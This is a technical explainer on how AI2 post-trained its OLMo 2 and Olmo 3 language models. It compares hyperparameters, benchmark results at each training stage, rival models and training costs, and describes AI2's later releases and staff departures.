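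Anyone who wants to repeat the training will find different values in the paper and on the model cards:

| Setting | Paper | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| DPO learning rate, 7B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| DPO learning rate, 13B | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| PPO learning rate, 7B | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| PPO $\beta$, 7B | 0.07 or 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GRPO learning rate, 32B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
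| GRPO $\beta$, 32B | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Most of the 7B differences probably arose because AI2 trained the model twice. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT*, AI2 noticed after the November release that its post-trained models split text by different rules than the base models. It retrained them and kept the originals as "preview" models. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct*, the source of the 7B PPO values on the right, is the card for a preview model, and the DPO card also lists preview scores. On the tests as AI2 ran them at the time, retraining lowered the 7B average from 55.7 to 54.8 and raised the 13B average from 61.4 to 62.0.

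Retraining can't explain the tenfold difference in the 32B model's $\beta$. The card's value is more trustworthy because AI2 copied the command from the training job. The paper also gives two SFT learning rates for the 7B model. It marks $2 \times 10^{-5}$ as the final choice, but that rate is missing from its table of trial runs, where $1 \times 10^{-5}$ did best.

### Gains and losses at each stage

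The main average covers ten tests. The last column covers five that AI2 kept aside while developing the Tülu 3 recipe.

| Model and stage | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B SFT | 51.4 | 10.2 | 74.6 | 25.3 | 66.9 | 94.6 | 29.8 |
| 7B DPO | 55.9 | 27.9 | 82.6 | 30.3 | 73.0 | 93.7 | 31.8 |
| 7B RLVR (final) | 56.5 | 29.1 | 85.1 | 32.5 | 72.3 | 93.3 | 32.2 |
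| 13B SFT | 56.6 | 11.5 | 76.3 | 29.5 | 68.6 | 94.3 | 33.0 |
| 13B DPO | 62.0 | 38.3 | 82.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 90.3 | 35.5 |
| 13B RLVR (final) | 63.4 | 39.5 | 87.4 | 39.2 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 35.2 |
| 32B SFT | 61.7 | 16.9 | 78.4 | 35.9 | 72.4 | 93.8 | 39.3 |
| 32B DPO | 68.8 | 44.1 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 83.8 | 91.9 | 43.8 |
| 32B RLVR (final) | 68.8 | 42.8 | 87.6 | 49.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 44.9 |

DPO brought most of the improvement after SFT, adding 4.5 to 7.1 points. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 40% to 50% of that gain. A GPT-4 model judges that test, so some of the gain may come from biases it shares with GPT-4o, which rated the training pairs. But DPO also raised GSM8K, MATH and IFEval scores at every model size, whereas it had lowered the first OLMo's GSM8K score.

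RLVR added 2.1 points to the 1B model's average, 0.6 to the 7B's and 1.4 to the 13B's, but nothing to the 32B's. The 32B gained an average of 0.7 points on the nine tests other than safety, but its safety score fell by 6 points during RLVR, which cancelled the gain. Overall, the 32B's safety score fell from 93.8 after SFT to 85.9 in the final model.

Walsh and colleagues do not explain the fall. The RLVR data came from maths and formatting tasks, so the model got no reward for refusing a harmful request. The small $\beta$ in the 32B command may also have let the model drift further from its earlier behaviour. The 1B model, the other one trained with GRPO, lost 2.3 points on safety during RLVR, while the two PPO models lost 0.6 or less. AI2 changed the data and the length of training along with the algorithm, so GRPO itself may not have caused the larger losses.

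Results on the unseen tests cast doubt on how well the maths gains generalise. DPO and RLVR together raised MATH scores by 7.2 points at 7B, 9.7 at 13B and 13.8 at 32B, but changed scores on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen set of computer-generated school problems, by only $+0.1$, $-0.3$ and $+1.3$. The models seem to have improved mainly on the kinds of problem they were trained on. Instruction-following transferred better at 32B, where RLVR raised the score on unfamiliar constraints from 26.8 to 33.1. This is still far below the model's 85.6 on IFEval, whose constraints resemble those in its training data.

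### Against Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The table compares the final models with their main rivals of early 2025. The third column is the average without DROP, a reading test. Training compute is Walsh and colleagues' estimate for the base model, in units of $10^{23}$ operations.

| Model | Average of ten | Without DROP | DROP | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.5 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
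| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.6 | 62.3 | 54.4 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 71.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 16 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68.8 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 70.3 | 48.3 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7 | 69.0 | 36.3 | unknown |

OLMo 2 7B trailed its rivals, and the recipe is unlikely to be the main reason. Tülu 3 8B, which AI2 built from Llama 3.1 with nearly the same recipe, averaged 60.7. OLMo 2's base model had slightly outscored Llama's on Walsh and colleagues' base-model tests, 62.9 to 61.8, but after post-training OLMo 2 finished about 18 points behind Tülu 3 on BIG-Bench Hard, 11 on MATH and 10 on IFEval. Meta had used four times as much compute to train its base model, which may have given it more abilities for post-training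 to build on. OLMo 2 led by 18 points in safety, which narrowed the gap between the two models' averages. Without that test, it would trail Tülu 3 by 6.6 points.

AI2's launch announcement, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), reports higher safety scores for the 7B and 13B models than before and attributes the change to a bug in the original evaluation. The 7B model's score rose from 80.6 to 93.3. The competing models' scores did not change, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether AI2 tested them again.

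A different correction moved Qwen 2.5 14B ahead of OLMo 2 13B. AI2's earlier model cards had OLMo 2 ahead, 62.0 to 60.8, but listed Qwen's BIG-Bench Hard score as 34.0. The paper gives that score as 78.4, and this change alone is enough to put Qwen ahead.

The best-known result has a similar problem. AI2 presented the 32B model as the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a suite of academic benchmarks. Its average was also 0.7 points higher than Qwen 2.5 32B's. The leads over Qwen and GPT-4o mini both depend on the DROP benchmark, and AI2 acknowledged in the announcement that formatting problems had greatly lowered both models' scores on tests such as DROP. Qwen's scores fit that explanation, falling from 54.4 at 7B to 34.2 at 72B as the models grow.

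Without DROP, OLMo 2 scores 67.8, behind Qwen 2.5 32B at 70.3 and GPT-4o mini at 69.0. With DROP included, Qwen would have tied OLMo 2 by scoring 55.2 on it, barely more than Qwen's 7B model scored. OLMo 2 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than 8 points with or without DROP.

OLMo 2 32B was somewhat weaker than Qwen 2.5 32B overall, and far weaker on MATH, where it scored 49.7 to Qwen's 77.9. It used about a third of the training compute, although the estimate for Qwen assumes the maximum of 18 trillion tokens because Alibaba has not disclosed the exact number. The comparison also excludes code, which was in Tülu 3's test suite, because Walsh and colleagues had not made it a target skill for OLMo 2.

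### Licences and the closed judge

AI2 wanted to release OLMo 2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it only used answers from models whose licences it considered acceptable. The published list of these models has 19 entries, although the paper's text gives 20. It contains none of Meta's Llama chat models, but it does include two Tülu 2 models, which AI2 had built on Llama 2, and GPT-4o, a closed model. It also includes two of Google's Gemma 2 models, so Google's terms apply alongside the Apache licence, as they do for the January 2025 OLMoE.

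The judge, GPT-4o, was also closed. AI2 released the preference pairs, so anyone can repeat the DPO training without access to GPT-4o. But nobody outside OpenAI can examine how GPT-4o was trained to prefer one answer to another, and anyone who wants to extend the dataset in the same way needs OpenAI's service. AI2 also used GPT-4o to write about 230 million tokens of maths problems and solutions for the base model's mid-training.

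The training is much easier to repeat. AI2's *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*, part of the Open-Instruct documentation, provides scripts for the 7B, 13B and 32B models, and AI2 reports that its reruns roughly matched the originals. It compared them using internal evaluation tools that it had not yet worked out how to release, although the OLMES test suite is public. AI2 also released a checkpoint from every 20 steps of the 32B model's reinforcement learning, so researchers can look for when the safety score began to fall.

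## Olmo 3 and its reasoning models

OLMo 2 answered questions directly. By 2025, leading models were writing out thousands of words of reasoning before answering, and AI2 rebuilt its recipe so that Olmo 3 would do the same. It released Olmo 3 in 7B and 32B sizes in November 2025, followed by an improved 32B version, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at AI2, later conceded in *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that AI2 had been too slow to react to reasoning models.

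AI2 built three kinds of Olmo 3 model from the same base model. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer. Olmo 3 Instruct omits the trace and can call tools such as a search engine. AI2 trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which is mainly for research, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. AI2 began preparing the base model for reasoning before post-training by including reasoning traces in its mid-training and extending its context to about 65,000 tokens, up from 4,096 in OLMo 2's pretraining.

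### The Dolci datasets

AI2 calls its new post-training data Dolci. The table gives the number of SFT examples, DPO pairs and reinforcement learning prompts for the two main variants.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 2.26 million | 2.15 million |
| DPO | 200,000 | 259,922 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 171,950 |

Maths, science and code make up 72% of the SFT data for Think. Ai2 generated most of the reasoning traces with two open-weight models, using Alibaba's QwQ-32B for most of the maths and code and for the prompts with precise constraints, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. Many maths questions appear 16 times, each time with a different trace. Ai2 removed code that failed its tests, answers that broke a stated constraint, and traces that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

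To choose the mix, AI2 trained trial models, each on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source. Most sources raised the score on at least one test but often lowered scores on others. Adding prompts with precise constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the HumanEval coding score from 35.4 to 25.0.

AI2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. In a 7B trial, this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, and answers stayed short. The Instruct data includes about 228,000 examples of tool use. In most of them, a language model simulated the tool's output, which is much cheaper than running real tools.

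### Delta learning

AI2 tried to improve the 7B Think model with more SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B, a much stronger reasoning model from Alibaba. The average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. AI2 then used the same answers as the preferred answers in DPO pairs, with answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. This time the average rose to 72.9.

This method is called delta learning, because the useful signal is the difference (delta) in quality between the two answers. The gradients of the two losses suggest why it can work when imitation fails:

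$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q)$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(y^+)-s(y^-)\,]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid q)\big]$$

SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the preferred answer, including its phrasing and any habits worse than the model's own. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answer. If both Qwen models restate an algebra problem in the same way, but only the larger one notices a sign error, the shared opening largely cancels out and most of the update comes from the part where the answers differ. The preferred answer can therefore be useful even if it is no better than what Olmo would write, as long as it is better than the rejected one in a way that Olmo can learn from.

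Ai2 explains the failure of SFT more simply, saying that Qwen's answers were weaker than the data Olmo had already seen. The gains were uneven, with the score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, rising from 58.8 to 66.3 and the score on IFEval falling from 79.7 to 75.2.

Experiments on the Instruct model also support the emphasis on contrast between good and bad answers. AI2 first updated the OLMo 2 method with a newer GPT judge and stronger models to write the answers, but the new data did no better than the old (an average of 55.4 against 55.5), probably because the answers had become too uniformly good. Making sure that some answers came from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer, instead of a random one as in OLMo 2, raised it to 57.4.

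Adding these pairs to the Qwen pairs raised the average score from 57.6 to 60.4. About 70% of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, so the benefit of combining them may be fairly narrow.

Larger models also tend to write longer answers, and training on these can make a model ramble. For the chat part of the Instruct data, AI2 kept only pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning. AI2 suspects this is because a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer in that stage.

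### OlmoRL

OlmoRL is AI2's version of GRPO, together with the software that runs it. For $G$ answers to one prompt, it maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min(w_{i,t},\, c)\, \min\!\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights before the update. Because of the clipping, moving this ratio past a limit in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. AI2 set the upper limit slightly further from 1 than the lower limit so that the model can learn unlikely but useful tokens faster.

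Ordinary GRPO divides the advantage $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight. AI2 wanted to avoid this, so OlmoRL omits the division. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer now gets $+0.75$ instead of $+1.73$. If only one is correct, it gets $+0.94$ instead of $+3.87$. When all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, OlmoRL discards the group and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

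The program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The factor $w_{i,t}$ corrects for this difference. It is the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at $c$. AI2 also dropped the KL penalty that had kept OLMo 2 close to its starting point, and found that training remained stable without it.

For OLMo 2, the rewards covered only maths and precise instructions. Olmo 3 has four kinds of task:

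| Task | How the answer earns its reward |
|---|---|
| Maths | A program compares it with the reference answer; 1 or 0 |
| Code | The code runs against tests; AI2 tried both all-or-nothing rewards and the share of tests passed |
| Instruction following | A program checks every constraint; 1 only if the answer meets them all |
| Chat | Qwen 3 32B gives a score from 0 to 1, with a reference answer where one exists |

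The chat reward is a model's rating, so it is "verifiable" only in a loose sense, but it was useful. When Ai2 trained on instruction following alone, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on the full mix kept both high.

### Open-Instruct and OLMo-core

AI2 moved SFT from Open-Instruct to OLMo-core, its pretraining codebase, which made SFT eight times faster. Reinforcement learning stayed in Open-Instruct. DPO almost certainly did too, since OLMo-core did not yet fully support DPO and AI2 lists Open-Instruct as its post-training code.

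In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating answers. Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,000. For the 32B model, AI2 used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate answers and 8 more to train the model. In a typical run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125.

Open-Instruct therefore runs the two jobs in parallel. A "learner" updates the weights while a pool of "actors" writes answers and puts them in a queue. In the older design, an actor waited for its whole batch of answers to finish before starting the next batch, which AI2 estimates would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. Now an actor starts a new answer as soon as one finishes. Actors also receive new weights in the middle of an answer, so one version of the model may begin a long answer and a later version may finish it.

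In a two-hour benchmark, these changes and better engineering raised generation speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Updating the weights mid-answer helped most, more than doubling the speed. A full 7B run took 6 days on the newer system, down from about 15, with similar results.

### What each stage added to Think 32B

The averages below are simple means of the 17 scores AI2 published for each model. OMEGA is a set of maths problems, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IFBench tests whether models follow constraints that differ from IFEval's.

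| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR (Olmo 3) | Longer RLVR (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 78.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 47.7 | 50.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
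| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 | 82.7 |

Most of the model's reasoning ability came from SFT. DPO improved chat, code and maths but slightly weakened instruction following. RLVR then raised instruction following above its level before DPO.

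For Olmo 3.1, AI2 continued the same reinforcement learning run from step 750 to step 2,300. More than 70% of the average gain came from IFBench and safety. The IFBench gain needs some caution because the training prompts included constraints from IFBench's companion training set, so the model had practised a very similar task, though not with the test's own constraints. The longer run lowered the AlpacaEval score to its level after SFT.

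The safety gain of nearly 15 points is harder to explain. Ai2 says most benchmarks outside maths, reasoning and instruction following were largely unchanged, and the training mix has no separate safety category. The chat judge may have rewarded sensible refusals. OLMo 2 32B, by contrast, lost 6 points on safety during RLVR.

AI2 also tested whether DPO was worth keeping before reinforcement learning. It ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B model from two starting points and averaged ten tests:

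| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO alone beat RLVR alone, and the two together did best. Starting from DPO gave a 2.2-point advantage, but these are single runs, and a third of that advantage comes from GPQA, one of the noisiest tests. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when given up to 32 attempts at each. This supports starting from DPO, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes finds.

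Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, including roughly 9 days of post-training. AI2 puts the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier experiments on smaller models. According to AI2, the extra training for Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price. Scores were still rising when AI2 stopped for lack of computing power.

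### RL-Zero as a test for contamination

Researchers often test reinforcement learning methods by applying them directly to a base model, usually one of the Qwen models. Some found that scores improved even when the rewards were random, possibly because the base model had already seen the test problems and training brought out the memorised answers. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this, because the company has not released Qwen's training data.

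For RL-Zero, AI2 prepared 13,300 maths problems and removed any that overlapped with the base model's training data or the tests. Training with real rewards greatly improved the 7B model's AIME scores, while training with random rewards produced no gains on any benchmark, which is good evidence that the gains came from learning and not from leaked answers. AI2 also trained separate versions on code, instruction following and a mix of tasks. The mixed version improved in every domain, but less than the specialised versions did, which makes it a useful test case for methods that must balance several goals.

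### Against Qwen 3 and other models

Olmo 3.1 Think's average is 1.5 points higher than Qwen 3 32B's, but Qwen leads by about 1.2 points if IFBench and the safety test are excluded. Olmo is better at competition maths and clearly worse at logic puzzles, code and science questions. Qwen 3 VL 32B, a later model that also handles images, scores higher than both. The 7B Think model matches Qwen 3 8B on the MATH benchmark but trails it by 11 points on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

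These are still strong results for a model trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. However, Olmo 3 also relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which generated much of the SFT data, supplied both the chosen and rejected responses in the Think model's preference pairs, and judged its chat answers.

K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters, is the closest fully open rival to Olmo 3.1 Think in AI2's comparison. AI2 lists two IFEval scores for K2-V2, 68.7 and 85.3, and two for IFBench. Olmo 3.1 Think has the higher average whichever scores are right, although AI2 allowed K2-V2 only a quarter of the tokens per answer that its developers allow.

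Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B has similar strengths and weaknesses. It scored 57.9 on AIME 2025, far above the 21.3 that Qwen 3 32B scored with reasoning switched off, but it did worse than that Qwen 3 model on MMLU, GPQA and function calling. Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct beat Olmo on 16 of 20 tests.

### Releases and departures in 2026

AI2 released Open-Instruct 0.2.0 on 2 March 2026. According to the release notes, it fixed a major bug in which one memory-saving mode discarded gradients when a run added them up over several small batches before updating the weights. An affected run would have learned from only part of its data. The release also added environments for reinforcement learning, including a Docker sandbox where a model can run code during training. A new version of DPO, built on OLMo-core, should be much faster than the old one.

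Olmo Hybrid, also from March, is a 7B model that replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so it needs much less memory for long inputs. Merrill, Li and colleagues report in *Olmo Hybrid* that the base model reached Olmo 3 7B's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens.

Much of that advantage disappeared in post-training. With the Olmo 3 recipe, the hybrid gained on knowledge but lost on extended reasoning, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Lambert's best guess is that a different architecture needs different teacher models. The memory savings should also have made reinforcement learning more efficient, but immature generation software made it less efficient than for the ordinary 7B model. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* model card lists SFT and DPO versions but no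 RLVR version. SFT ran in OLMo-core, but it is unclear whether DPO used Open-Instruct.

The five Olmicro models of November 2026 are base models with a similar hybrid design. Ai2 reports that even the smallest became substantially better at maths after post-training with relatively little computing. Their code is in a separate repository, and it is unclear whether this post-training used Open-Instruct.

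Meanwhile, AI2 lost many of the people who had built these models. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* counted at least ten former staff at Microsoft, including chief executive Ali Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team. Six of the ten were among Olmo 3's 30 core contributors. Lambert, another core contributor, also left AI2, and wrote in Interconnects about never getting another big post-training project started after Olmo 3.

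When Farhadi's departure was announced, AI2's board said that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded, GeekWire reported. On 30 November, AI2 wrote that its commitment to accessible research "remains unchanged", but it did not promise a successor to the 32B model. In October it had released Olmo-core 3, training software for large mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that it at least wants to remain able to build larger fully open models.

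Olmo 3.1 32B remains Olmo's flagship, as neither Olmo Hybrid nor Olmicro replaces it. Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.5, so the flagship is probably further behind the best open-weight models than AI2's tables show. Among the smaller base models, Olmo Hybrid scores 55.1 on maths and 32.4 on code, well below Qwen 3 8B's 67.2 and 46.1. Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on AI2's base-model tests, almost level with SmolLM3 3B's 56.7, though it was trained on less than half as much data.
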